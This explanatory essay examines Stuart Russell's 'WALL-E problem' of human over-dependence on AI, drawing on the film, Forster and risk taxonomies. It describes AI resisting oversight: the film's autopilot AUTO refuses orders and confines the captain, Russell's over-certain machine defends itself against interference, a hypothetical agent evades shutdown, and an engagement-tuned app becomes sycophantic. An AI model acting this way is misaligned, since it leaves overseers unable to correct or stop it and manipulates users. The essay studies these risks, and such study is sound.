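# The WALL-E problem: human over-dependence on AI as a risk distinct from misuse and loss of control

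## The claim and where it comes from

The WALL-E problem is the danger that people will hand so much of their work and judgement to artificial intelligence (AI) that they lose the ability, or the will, to manage without it. The name comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. In the December 2018 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Stuart Russell*, he described loss of control, misuse and overuse as three ways advanced AI could go badly wrong. He called overuse "the WALL-E problem" after the 2008 animated film whose human characters live on a spaceship and leave everything to machines. He discussed it only briefly, for about five minutes of nearly an hour and a half. *Stuart Russell Featured in MIT Interview* (2018), from Russell's research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, presented the conversation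 as one about general intelligence and AI risks.

An AI system is a computer program, sometimes with a robot body, that does things people need intelligence to do, such as translating a letter or reading an X-ray. In May 2023, Russell gave CNN the definition his field has mostly used, under which a system is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. A navigation app that gets the driver to the airport meets this definition. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. An agent asked to repair a website reads the code, tries a change, tests the result and tries again. Delegation means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that would otherwise fall to a person.

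Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims people did not intend, in ways people cannot stop or correct. Russell told Fridman that a machine certain of its objective has no incentive to listen to anyone, and may acquire resources or defend itself against interference because both help it achieve that objective. Misuse means that someone deliberately uses AI to do harm. Russell's example is "Dr. Evil", who wants to take over the world and has no interest in the safe, controllable systems that others have worked out how to build. Overuse means that people become unable or unwilling to do without AI, even though it works as intended and they mean well.

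### Guests on a cruise ship

Russell expected people to turn over the management of their civilisation to machines gradually, "as we are already doing", until they were no longer "the masters of technology". He compared the result to being a guest on a cruise ship, "which is fine for a week, but not for the rest of eternity".

A civilisation needs engineers, doctors and sanitation workers, and people train for these jobs because somebody has to do them. Russell argued that once machines do the work, people lose the incentive to learn, so they will not learn, and, as he put it on the Lex Fridman Podcast, "then it's really hard to recover".

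Fridman objected that technology in general, not just AI, detaches people from such knowledge. Russell granted that it does "a bit", but thought AI differed from every earlier way of storing knowledge. Someone has to read and understand a manual on sewage treatment before it can be put to use, which is why each generation has had to teach the next. Russell estimates that this teaching has taken about a trillion person-years so far. An AI system that understood sanitation could run the sewers itself, so people would no longer have a practical reason to learn how. If he is right, the long record of false alarms about writing, calculators and search engines is a poor guide to what AI will do, since none of those inventions could act on what it stored.

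Russell also told Fridman that overuse is "not a technical problem" and that AI cannot solve it. He imagined well-designed machines that would recognise how much people value their autonomy and decline to help too much. Such a machine would refuse to fly a climber to the top of Everest, because the benefit comes from climbing it. He feared that people, being "short-sighted and lazy", would override the refusal. This is in tension with his own remedy for loss of control, which is to build machines that defer to people, because a machine that lets its owner switch it off may also give in when its owner insists on too much help.

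### How Russell developed the idea

Russell returned to the matter in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) under the heading of enfeeblement, the decline of human skill and agency across a society through dependence on machines. (Agency here means the capacity to form one's own aims and act on them effectively; dependence means being unable to give up a system without great hardship.) The book also offers an explanation for why sensible people might let this happen. Any one person may see no point in studying hard for years to learn what a machine already knows, but if everyone reasons that way, the species loses its autonomy. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons, in which individually reasonable choices add up to a ruinous result. This explanation is stronger than one based on laziness, because it would apply to industrious people too.

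Robert Wiblin drew out another implication of the book when he introduced Russell on the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in 2020. He asked how children who never have to do anything, and never expect to need a job, will become informed enough to work out what they want AI to do. An enfeebled public would be bad at instructing even perfectly obedient machines.

In that interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell argues mostly from culture. He does not think scientific curiosity comes naturally to people, and his example is children who grow up in the wild, who learn to survive but do not write poetry or study physics. This is weak evidence, because such children had no human company and the passengers on Russell's cruise ship would have plenty. His other argument is better. He says schools give grades and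 academies give Nobel prizes mostly because societies need competent people, and when that need disappears, the system of rewards might "decay very rapidly unless we take steps to avoid it". He calls a human race without purpose, learning or much autonomy "another disaster", and lists it with nuclear war and the destruction of the biosphere by climate change.

In a more everyday version of the Everest example, he also said that a properly designed machine would sometimes tell its owner to tie his own shoelaces, as parents do when a child reaches a certain age. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because the parent decides when to stop helping.

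By 2021 Russell had a proposal for dealing with one of the three dangers, loss of control, but considered the other two unsolved. He presented the proposal in *The Future of AI*, a set of slides for a Berkeley course that spring. A robot tries to satisfy human preferences without knowing exactly what they are, so it asks questions, seeks permission and learns from what people do. The slides include a theorem that such a robot has a positive incentive to let itself be switched off. On the summary slide Russell called AI of this kind "possible and desirable". Underneath he wrote, "Problems of misuse and overuse are completely unsolved."

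ChatGPT's public release in November 2022 brought the worry into everyday life. In the CNN interview, Russell asked how anyone could motivate students to write essays that the chatbot could produce in two seconds. He again cited *WALL-E*, which he said shows people "infantilized and enfeebled". He predicted that general-purpose AI, which could quickly learn any field where human intellect matters, would "massively accelerate" an existing tendency. Losing the incentive "to learn and to be capable of anything", he said, would be "another form of catastrophe". In an undated talk (GoTranscript, *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*), he described teaching as an unbroken chain going back tens of thousands of generations and asked what happens if it breaks.

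Overuse has never been the danger that Russell stresses most. When he spoke to reporters in February 2026, the warning that made the headline in The Jakarta Post's *AI arms race risks human extinction warns top computing expert* (2026) was about AI systems taking control, with human civilisation as "collateral damage". He most recently discussed overuse in an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR in November 2026. According to the English summary in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he said that children who hand demanding mental work to AI can quickly lose the ability to think independently, and that a good AI tutor should motivate pupils instead of simply supplying answers. The same interview covers misuse, in the form of biological weapons made with freely available models, and loss of control, which he would guard against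 with a shutdown code that a dangerous model could not disable. Russell therefore still describes all three dangers he did in 2018, but his account of overuse has shifted from the gradual decline of a civilisation to the rapid decline of a schoolchild's abilities. Researchers can test the newer claim now, though it could be true of many children without the larger prediction coming true.

### Butler, Wiener and Joy

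Russell does not present the fear as new. He recommends E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people depend on a machine they no longer understand, to everyone he discusses it with. Other writers expressed parts of the same idea before and after Forster.

In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He wrote that machines were evolving faster than animals or plants and that people were becoming more subservient to them by the day. He expected machines to keep human beings much as human beings keep horses and dogs, not to exterminate them, and he supposed that people would probably be better off under "the beneficent rule of the machines" than in their wild state. But he then called for war to the death against every machine. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872),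 a fictional scholar argues more directly that people depend on machines, claiming that the human race would be extinct in six weeks if it lost all its tools and all knowledge of how to make them. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this, since he enjoyed pushing an argument to absurdity, but his letter already describes the combination of comfort and subjection that makes the WALL-E problem an odd sort of catastrophe.

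Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), is better known for warning about loss of control than about over-dependence. In a 1960 article he wrote that anyone who starts a machine he cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one he really wants. His last book, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), adds a warning closer to overuse. Wiener attacked people who pass a hard decision to a machine to escape responsibility for it, and he told readers not to look forward to "a comfortable hammock in which we can lie down" while robots wait on them. He believed that machines would demand more thought from people, and that those who used them as an excuse to stop thinking would come to harm. Russell's worry is different because he asks what would happen if machines did let people live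 in such comfort, which Wiener thought they would not.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought dependence to a wide readership in April 2000 with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* magazine. Most of the essay is about robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology that might copy themselves out of control, but near the start Joy quotes a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, which he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kaczynski argues that people will let machines make more and more decisions simply because the machines' decisions bring better results. Eventually, the decisions needed to keep society going will become too complex for humans to make intelligently, and people will be unable to switch the machines off because "turning them off would amount to suicide". Joy condemned Kaczynski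 but thought his reasoning deserved an answer. Of all the earlier versions of the claim, this one is the closest to Russell's, because it includes both a motive for delegating and a reason why delegation cannot be undone. But in Kaczynski's version the machines end up in effective control, while Russell's passengers could in principle still give the orders but would no longer be competent to give good ones.

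### The argument in five premises

Russell has made his case in pieces, across a book and several interviews. Put together, the pieces form an argument with five premises.

1. People will delegate to AI whatever it does better or more cheaply than they do.
2. Those who delegate lose skills, or never gain them, and stop judging for themselves.
3. When learning is no longer necessary, too few people learn for knowledge to be passed on.
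4. The change is gradual and hard to reverse.
5. The result would be a catastrophe even if the machines stayed safe and obliging.

Therefore, solving misuse and loss of control would still leave a third problem.

The first premise rests on ordinary economics. Russell told CNN that things cost money largely because making them takes other people's time, and that if AI supplied that time for free, everyone on earth could live well. The same benefit that makes AI worth building also gives people a reason to delegate to it. As worded, the premise is sweeping, but a weaker version could still support the argument. People might keep cooking and gardening for pleasure, but Russell's conclusion would still apply to them if they had delegated power stations, medicine and government to AI.

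The second premise covers two kinds of loss in individuals. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice, and never-skilling is not acquiring a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. The third premise is about a society, and individual losses are far from enough to establish it. Most people today cannot set a broken bone or repair a transformer, and civilisation copes because enough others can. Whether the third premise follows from the second therefore depends on how many skilled people a society needs.

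The argument needs both parts of the fourth premise, that the change is gradual and that it is hard to undo. If the change were sudden, people would notice and might resist, and if it were easy to undo, they could wait and see. Russell compares the gradual change to slowly heating the water around a frog. He claims it would be hard to undo because people who have no reason to learn will not start again.

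Unlike the other premises, which are predictions, the fifth is a value judgement. Someone could accept every prediction and reply that the passengers are safe, well fed and content, so it is unclear who has been harmed. Russell answers that human beings want autonomy and do not want to be passengers in the long run, although he also expects them to choose to become passengers.

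## What the film WALL-E shows and where the comparison fails

Russell named overuse after *WALL-E*, an animated love story between two robots that Pixar released in June 2008. The film took more than $530 million at the box office and won the Academy Award for best animated feature, so Russell can expect many listeners to know which people he has in mind.

The story opens in 2805 on an Earth covered in rubbish. One corporation, Buy n Large, had come to run the shops, banks and transport, and its chief executive was also president of the planet. About 700 years earlier, the company moved the population onto spaceships for what it advertised as a five-year cruise and left robots behind to clean up. WALL-E is the last of these robots still working. He finds a seedling and gives it to EVE, a probe searching for plant life, and a rocket carries them both to her ship, the Axiom.

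The Axiom's passengers spend their days in hovering chairs, looking at screens, while robots attend to them. They no longer walk, and they notice so little that one passenger learns the ship has a swimming pool only after looking up. The captain has almost nothing to do because an autopilot called AUTO flies the ship. He is relieved when the seedling goes missing and the signal to return home looks like a false alarm. He has never seen a book before, and Shmoop's study guide *WALL-E Foolishness and Folly Quotes* notes that he expects the printed manual to obey his voice.

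Then WALL-E shakes the captain's hand and leaves dirt on it. The captain has the ship's computer analyse the dirt, hears the word "earth" and asks for a definition, and by evening he is asking about farms and dancing. When EVE recovers the seedling and brings it to him, he decides everyone must return to Earth. AUTO refuses and confines him to his quarters. The captain gets out, struggles to his feet and switches AUTO off, and the ship takes its passengers home.

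### AUTO and Buy n Large

AUTO is a case of loss of control. In 2110 the chief executive decided that the clean-up had failed and sent the autopilots a secret order never to return. In his recorded message, reproduced in Shmoop's *WALL-E Duty Quotes*, he reasons that it will be "easier for everyone to remain in space". Almost seven centuries later AUTO still obeys him, although the seedling shows that plants can grow on Earth again. It plays the message when the captain demands to hear it, but refuses to turn the ship round. AUTO is the kind of over-certain machine Russell described to Fridman. The fit is not perfect, since somebody did intend AUTO's aim, but he is long dead and the people on board cannot revise it.

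Overuse of AI is supposed to be a danger even when machines obey, but in the film only AUTO's mutiny stops the captain from flying home once he wants to. Overuse still does some harm. Nobody seems to have asked why a five-year cruise was still going on after 700 years, and AUTO would have found it harder to lock out a crew that knew how to fly the ship.

Buy n Large also complicates the comparison. The first passengers had little choice, because the planet was poisonous, and the company sold them helplessness as a luxury from the start, whereas Russell expects people to drift into dependence. Its advertisement promised a round-the-clock automated crew and hovering chairs that meant "no need to walk". A writer for Inside Higher Ed, an American news site about universities, described how the corporation pampers the passengers and prods them to consume. When a voice announces that blue is in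 fashion, they press a button and their red outfits turn blue. Infants on board learn from a robot that Buy n Large is their "very best friend". Companies that profit from their customers' helplessness may well be more likely than laziness to make people dependent. If so, the problem is partly one of commercial power, and urging individuals to keep up their skills would do little about that.

### Why the passengers look like babies

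Andrew Stanton, who directed and co-wrote the film, did not set out to warn anyone about automation. In the CinemaBlend interview *WALL-E's Andrew Stanton*, he said a NASA adviser had told him that astronauts on a long voyage would permanently lose bone unless engineers got the simulated gravity right the whole way. Some people had objected that such travellers would become "a big blob", which Stanton thought was perfect. In an early version, his humans were blobs of Jell-O who had forgotten that they were human. That proved too bizarre, so he turned them into "big babies". He told WORLD, a Christian magazine, that he started by asking what would happen if people had their food and health care taken care of and only "a perpetual vacation" to fill their time. He thought they would have no reason to grow up.

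The passengers' bodies therefore have two explanations, weightlessness and ease, and only ease relates to overuse. Discover's *WALL-E's Right* draws the same distinction for real astronauts, whose muscles waste and whose bones lose calcium because of zero gravity, not luxury. In the film, a recorded announcement quoted by Shmoop attributes "some slight bone loss" to microgravity and recommends a few laps of the jogging track. The response on board is "We have a jogging track?" The joke illustrates overuse rather well, since the remedy had always been available and nobody had wanted it.

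Stanton also told CinemaBlend about neoteny, a biological term for keeping juvenile features into adulthood, which he took to mean that nature stops supplying parts of the body that people don't need. This idea is weaker, because seven hundred years is fewer than thirty generations and children do not inherit the muscle loss their parents suffer from disuse. In Russell's argument, skills die out because nobody teaches them, so a baby born on his cruise ship could still learn anything a baby can learn today. The film's infantile humans make the damage look more biological than Russell claims it is.

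Daniel Engber objected to the film's imagery in his Slate article *Fat-E*. He argued that the film uses fat bodies to stand for a bloated culture, and that this works only for viewers who already believe fat people are weak-willed, lazy and stupid. He pointed out that obesity in the United States is most common among the poorest people, who consume less than the thin and rich do, and he imagined a fat viewer walking out past an audience that now saw her as part of the problem. He also wrote that genes explain as much as 80 per cent of the variation in body weight. A reply in Grist, an environmental magazine, pointed out that this figure applies only among people who live in the same environment, so it cannot predict what would happen if everyone began to live like the people in the film. The correction is sound, but Engber's objection to the stereotype does not depend on the figure.

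Stanton told Christianity Today that he wanted to show passengers so distracted that they had lost contact with the people beside them. He saw them as "victims of this system" and had not meant them to be "fat, lazy consumers".

Weight is a poor sign of dependence. TNW's *A beginner's guide to the AI apocalypse* (2020) uses "Wall-E syndrome" to mean total reliance on technology, but it describes a future in which AI plans people's diets and medicines so well that they stay healthy while living "a subservient existence". Anyone who expects over-dependent people to look like the Axiom's passengers would overlook these people.

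### A quick recovery

The film's ending contradicts the fourth premise, that dependence is hard to reverse. Humans have been idle for seven centuries, yet the captain, who was relieved to stay in space, is ready to fight to return to Earth after a short burst of curiosity. Passengers who have never walked leave the ship on foot, and the closing credits show them restoring the planet alongside the robots.

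Stanton meant this symbolically. In Movie Mom's *Director Andrew Stanton on 'Wall-E'*, he said that taking the humans from infant to toddler let him make "a huge statement about humanity starting over again". But he felt that half the audience at a test screening expected the humans to fail on Earth and die out. Those viewers had, in effect, accepted Russell's fourth premise. Pixar responded with the animated credits, which offered reassuring pictures but didn't explain how people who had never held a book would learn to feed themselves.

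The humans' recovery may depend on the machines. SF Encyclopedia's *WALL-E* describes the humans as "incidental" to the robots' victory. WALL-E and EVE bring the seedling, the ship's computer teaches the captain what a farm is, and robots help with the rebuilding. Because the humans return to Earth with all their robots, the film doesn't show that they can manage without them.

The captain's questions fit less well with Russell's third premise, that too few people will learn once learning is unnecessary. Nobody needs the captain to know about farms, but he asks about them because he is curious, and the same computer that made his knowledge unnecessary also makes it easy to acquire. The film is a reminder that people can learn out of curiosity, though it is not evidence that many people would do so without needing to.

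### "The Machine Stops"

In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined people who get no such rescue. They live underground, each alone in a small room where buttons summon food, baths, music and literature. Direct experience horrifies them, and they spend their time giving and hearing short lectures. Russell joked to 80,000 Hours that Forster "invented the MOOC in 1909", referring to online lecture courses that anyone can take. At home, the floor raises anything they drop. When a man boarding an airship drops his copy of the Book of the Machine, the instruction manual, he doesn't pick it up but feels the muscles of his arm to see how they have failed.

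Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, accepts this life, but her son Kuno does not. He builds up his strength by pacing a railway platform, climbs an old ventilation shaft to the surface and sees a living woman there before the Mending Apparatus, the Machine's repair system, drags him back. He tells his mother that people built the Machine to do their will, but "we cannot make it do our will now".

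In the years that follow, the authorities abolish the respirators that people use to visit the surface, and the inhabitants begin to worship the Machine openly. Forster also explains why they cannot repair it, and his explanation is closer to Russell's third premise than anything in *WALL-E*. The people who understood the whole Machine have died. They left full directions, but nobody now understands how the directions fit together. Each successor has mastered only a portion, and the better he knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's.

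The early faults are small, such as sighing noises in the music, foul bathwater and bad rhymes from the poetry machine. People complain, then get used to them. When the beds stop appearing, the committee in charge admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending, and the public sympathises and waits. During the panic that follows, the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to familiarise themselves with the central power station in France. Then communications fail everywhere, followed by the light and air supply, and Vashti and Kuno die with the rest of their city.

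The two stories differ most in what knowledge survives. On the Axiom, the computer can still explain farming to anyone who asks, so one curious man is enough to begin a recovery. In Forster's world, nobody understands the whole Machine, and people try to learn only when it is too late. Forster leaves some hope in the exiles who already live on the surface without the Machine. When Vashti predicts that some fool will start it up again, Kuno replies that humanity has learnt its lesson.

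It is also harder to say who is in control in Forster's story. AUTO follows an order, whereas the Machine has no obvious plan. A Central Committee announces each change, but Forster describes its members as yielding to pressures that come from no one knows where, and he drily calls the result progress. This is closer to the drift Russell describes than AUTO's mutiny is. But people in the story are also weak partly because their rulers breed them to be. Their society destroys unusually strong infants at birth, and the Committee refuses Kuno permission to become a father.

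They are also less happy than the passengers, who, as the TNW writer noticed, seem to enjoy themselves. Vashti is irritable, and after an unsuccessful lecture she sometimes asks for euthanasia. Yet she kisses the Book of the Machine each night and thinks her son is mad for wanting to live any other way.

Forster's disaster comes when the Machine breaks, and the danger in *WALL-E* comes when AUTO disobeys. Russell's fifth premise is about machines that keep working and obeying. Both stories show people living with such machines for a time, in Vashti's peaceful years before the music falters and on the Axiom before the seedling arrives, but we cannot tell from later events whether those years were already a catastrophe.

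### What a story can do for the argument

Forster wrote "The Machine Stops" as a reply to one of the "earlier heavens" of H. G. Wells, whose *A Modern Utopia* had appeared in 1905. Fiction is a good way to answer a utopia, because readers who think a life without work or hardship would obviously be good can meet Vashti, find that they would not want to be her, and ask what the utopia left out. Forster's story and *WALL-E* also let readers imagine people who are comfortable, incapable and unaware that anything is wrong, which is hard to do from a formal argument with five premises.

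These stories are not evidence of how likely such dependence is. A reviewer notes in Editor Eric's *The Machine Stops* that Forster never explains how his society came about or why the Machine finally fails, and a forecaster would need to know both. Stanton started with a lonely robot and worked backwards to explain why the humans had left. In 1994 he and his colleagues thought of a last robot on Earth that nobody had switched off. He told CinemaBlend that he then had to get everyone off the planet, and that he chose rubbish as the reason because an audience could grasp it in under a minute without dialogue. Details like these make dependence easier to picture, and so perhaps easier to believe in, even though each one is another thing that would have to come true.

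## How overuse differs from misuse, loss of control and loss of power

On the Axiom, overuse occurs alongside a disobedient autopilot and a company that profits from helplessness. Real cases are likely to be mixed too. Three questions are mostly enough to tell which part of the trouble is overuse.

1. Does anyone intend the harm?
2. Does the system do what its users want?
3. Does the harm come from single acts, or from the sum of many choices that were each reasonable?

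In pure overuse, nobody intends harm, the AI does what its users want, and the harm adds up over many uses. Suppose everyone in a town drives by navigation app. The app gets them where they are going and no single trip does them noticeable harm, but ten years later few of them could find the hospital with a paper map.

| | Does anyone intend the harm? | Does the system do what its users want? | Where does the harm come from? |
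|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes | Yes | Usually single acts |
| Loss of control | No | No | Single acts or many |
| Overuse | No | Yes | The sum of many reasonable choices |

In misuse, as in overuse, the system does what its user wants. For example, a chatbot may write convincing letters for a fraudster. Loss of control, like overuse, can happen without anyone intending harm, as when engineers build an AI agent that evades their attempts to switch it off.

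### Four hard cases

A company might tune a companion app, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner, to keep people talking for as long as possible. The company wants subscription income, and its customers' isolation is a by-product, so it does not exactly intend the harm. But if it has seen evidence of the harm and changes nothing, it is hard to tell apart from a company that does intend it.

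The app gives the customer what he wants at eleven at night, but perhaps not what he would want if he saw how many evenings he had spent on it that year. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that optimising a system for engagement can also make it sycophantic, so that it reinforces harmful beliefs its user already holds. If the makers never wanted that, the app has a mild version of the fault behind loss of control, though they can still correct it. I would call this overuse only if the customer would stand by his choices on reflection. The more the app works against his considered wishes, and the more the company knows it, the closer this comes to misuse.

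A government that makes people dependent on its AI to make them easier to rule is misusing it, because it intends the harm. To its citizens, this may look just like overuse, since each of them accepts an excellent free service. If the government falls and well-meaning successors inherit the system, nobody intends the harm any longer, but the citizens are no better able to manage without the AI, and punishing the culprits would not restore the skills they have lost.

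A doctor who follows one wrong AI diagnosis is an example of over-reliance, which means relying on an AI system where its output is wrong or unfit. This is not overuse, because the system failed to do what she wanted and the harm came from a single act. She may be as good a diagnostician as she ever was. Conversely, doctors at a hospital whose system never made a mistake could still become unable to diagnose anything without it. The first doctor's error would be part of a larger pattern of overuse if, after years of agreeing with the system, nobody on her ward could have caught it.

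In research on automation, "misuse" can mean over-reliance, with no suggestion of bad intent. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who worked in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), used the word this way in their 1997 paper "Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse." They used "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped, often after too many false alarms, and "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who remain. In a workplace, Russell's overuse may well begin with abuse in this sense, because a manager can bring it about while meaning well.

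An army that cannot fight without its AI intends to harm its enemies, but nobody intends the army's own loss of ability. The AI does what the commanders want, and the loss comes from years of purchasing and training decisions that each made sense, particularly if rival armies were making the same ones. This is therefore overuse, confined to one institution. It may not be a mistake, since armies can't fight without fuel or radios either, and they accept that dependence because they would lose without them. The three questions identify a kind of danger but don't measure how bad it is. If an enemy jams the AI on the first day of a war and the army is defeated, the causes are both a hostile act and the dependence that made it so effective.

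### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as these stop needing human participation. Jan Kulveit and five colleagues set out the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) as an alternative to stories in which AI systems suddenly seize control. As with overuse, nobody in their account has to intend the outcome, each AI system can do the job its owner bought it for, and the harm comes from the systems' combined effect.

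Their argument begins with why institutions serve people at all. People have some open control through voting and choosing what to buy. They also have less visible influence, because institutions cannot run without their cooperation and they can threaten to withdraw it. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on.

Then AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for human workers. A firm that replaces its accountants with AI saves money and may take business from firms that refuse. As this spreads, less of the economy's income reaches people as wages, so companies have less reason to care what wage earners want. AI systems also take over economic decisions that people used to make.

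A government that draws its revenue from AI companies also depends less on taxing workers, and one with automated officials and police depends less on anyone's consent. Political scientists have described a comparable pattern in oil-rich states, whose rulers can ignore citizens because they do not rely on taxing them. In Jedlička's summary of this part of the argument, the resulting state is effective but lacks mechanisms of democratic participation. Culture also changes as AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, some of which may exploit their weaknesses.

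These changes reinforce one another. Companies with fewer workers to placate can spend their profits on shaping laws and opinions in ways that make it easier to replace more workers. People can normally use one source of influence to repair another, for example by voting for laws that restrain companies, but that gets much harder when they are losing all of them at once. Kulveit and his colleagues conclude that this loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and could amount to an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, even if no AI system plots against anyone.

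Overuse takes away people's ability, while gradual disempowerment takes away their power. People can have one without the other. England's hand-loom weavers still knew how to weave after the power loom arrived, but they became powerless because mill owners no longer needed their skill. An infant king has formal power over his country but cannot read, and Russell's cruise passengers are in much the same position.

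Critch and Krueger (2020) had already separated the two losses in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Under "economic displacement of humans", they imagine autonomous corporations in mining, manufacturing and finance that trade with one another until they can sustain an economy without people. Humanity would then have nothing to bargain with, even if everyone remained mentally and physically capable. Critch and Krueger treat "human enfeeblement", in which AI makes people physically or mentally weaker, as a separate risk. Krueger later became one of Kulveit's co-authors.

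The distinction affects which remedies would work. If every citizen received shares in the AI companies, people would gain power without learning anything. Better schools would make them more capable, but a government that didn't need them could still ignore them. But each loss makes the other more likely. People who cannot judge a proposal gain little from being able to veto it, and people whose work nobody needs have less reason to learn, as Russell argued about sewage engineers.

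### Would people put up with it?

Kulveit and his colleagues describe a slide that meets little effective resistance. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticized this account in August 2026, along with a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. Both accounts rely on feedback loops, but according to Jedlička they include only those that make the danger worse and leave out those that would slow it down.

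The missing loops mostly involve people noticing what is happening and organising against it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded protective rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks later resistance could be stronger than the early revolts, because many of the workers now threatened are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and China's Communist Party tightly controls deployment, so he thinks a single worldwide slide is unlikely. Even the expectation of very powerful AI might cause an upheaval large enough to redirect its development, which he calls a "social singularity".

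Kulveit and his colleagues partly answer this in their original argument. Strikes and revolts work because rulers and employers need people, and AI would remove that need. Jedlička himself reports that the group expects security forces equipped with AI to hold off a revolution. His historical examples only partly help him, since he concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The British government also sent soldiers, who can refuse to fire, against the Luddites.

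He is surely right that a forecast with only one kind of feedback is poor. But he doesn't estimate how strong the opposing forces would be, and he presents his mechanisms as a way to widen the range of possible futures, not as a predictive model. He also accepts that the gradual scenarios could play out for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. His critique is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or the same everywhere, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could happen.

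The critique is weaker against overuse than against disempowerment, because people tend to revolt over things they want back. Jedlička draws on reactance theory, a psychological account of why people resist when they feel that someone is threatening a freedom they value. A weaver who has lost his living feels that threat, but the driver who has forgotten the way to the hospital probably does not, since he can still go wherever he likes.

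Some of Jedlička's other mechanisms would entrench dependence. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose livelihoods depend on AI and who defend it politically. He also cites a study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children at home formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. People may fight to keep machines they are attached to. His point about differences between countries does count against Russell, though, because skills that disappear in one country could survive in another.

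### Where lists of AI risks put overuse

Researchers who classify AI risks agree that something like overuse belongs on the list, but not on what sort of thing it is.

Critch and Krueger sort risks by how close they are to human extinction. In the first tier, someone deploys a "misaligned prepotent" AI, one that would transform the world in a way humanity could neither stop nor survive. The second tier covers social conditions that make such an event more likely, including enfeeblement, economic displacement, reckless races between developers and the breakdown of sensible discussion about the danger. If enfeeblement makes people and institutions worse at making decisions, they may mismanage the hazardous technologies that earlier generations left them, for instance by failing to notice that an AI system is dangerous or by releasing one by accident. Critch and Krueger add that enfeeblement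 would also raise the risk from technologies other than AI.

Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, listed enfeeblement among eight speculative hazards that contribute to existential risk. They give it the same standing as the others, which include weaponisation, deception and power-seeking by AI systems. They describe know-how eroding as people delegate more and more important functions, until humanity "loses the ability to self-govern", and they compare the result to *WALL-E*. Enfeeblement can count as an existential risk under their definition, which covers anything that permanently curtails humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anybody dies.

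The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that Peter Slattery and colleagues compiled from 74 earlier frameworks, sorts 1,725 documented risks into 24 types. Two of these types concern dependence and make up the section "human-computer interaction". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reproduces their definitions. Type 5.1, "overreliance and unsafe use", covers emotional or material dependence on AI, but also criminal exploitation of people's trust and inappropriate use of AI in a medical emergency. By the three tests, the criminal exploitation is misuse and the inappropriate use in an emergency is a single act of over-reliance, so only part of 5.1 is overuse.

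Type 5.2, "loss of human agency and autonomy", is closer to Russell's idea. It covers people delegating key decisions to AI and perhaps "becoming cognitively enfeebled". But it also includes AI decisions that diminish human control, so it combines the loss of ability with the loss of power. Another part of the WALL-E problem appears among the repository's economic risks, where one definition mentions "reduced appreciation for human skills".

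The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, has three broad categories of risk. Malicious use corresponds to misuse, and malfunctions include loss of control. The third category, systemic risks, covers AI's effects on jobs and on human autonomy, including whether reliance on AI weakens critical thinking. These categories come closest to Russell's three dangers. They also fit the distinction between harm from a single act and harm from the sum of many, since a systemic risk need not come from any one system or user.

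These labels may influence who takes on the problem. "Human-computer interaction" sounds like a matter for chatbot designers. If the harm is systemic, a better chatbot might well make it worse, and schools, employers and governments would bear more of the responsibility.

### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues also asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the repository's 24 risks. They ran three rounds from September to November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions repeatedly and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. MIT's summary of the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists overreliance, the misuse of dangerous capabilities, and AI systems that pursue unintended goals as examples of emerging risks. These are close to the three dangers Russell named in 2018.

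The experts thought some of these risks were more serious than others. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to estimate how bad it would be by 2030. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th out of 24. But when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, it ranked eighth. Weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power were in the top five on both measures, while loss of human agency was in neither top five.

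Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations for such gaps between concern and severity. Experts may find risks outside their own field more striking, or they may care about things that the severity scale does not fully capture. The second explanation is plausible for overreliance because the scale covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, environmental damage, and violations of rights and privacy, but not the loss of skills. A society could lose almost all its skills and still score low on this scale if the loss caused none of the listed harms. The five-year horizon also excludes most of what worries Russell, who is concerned with changes over generations.

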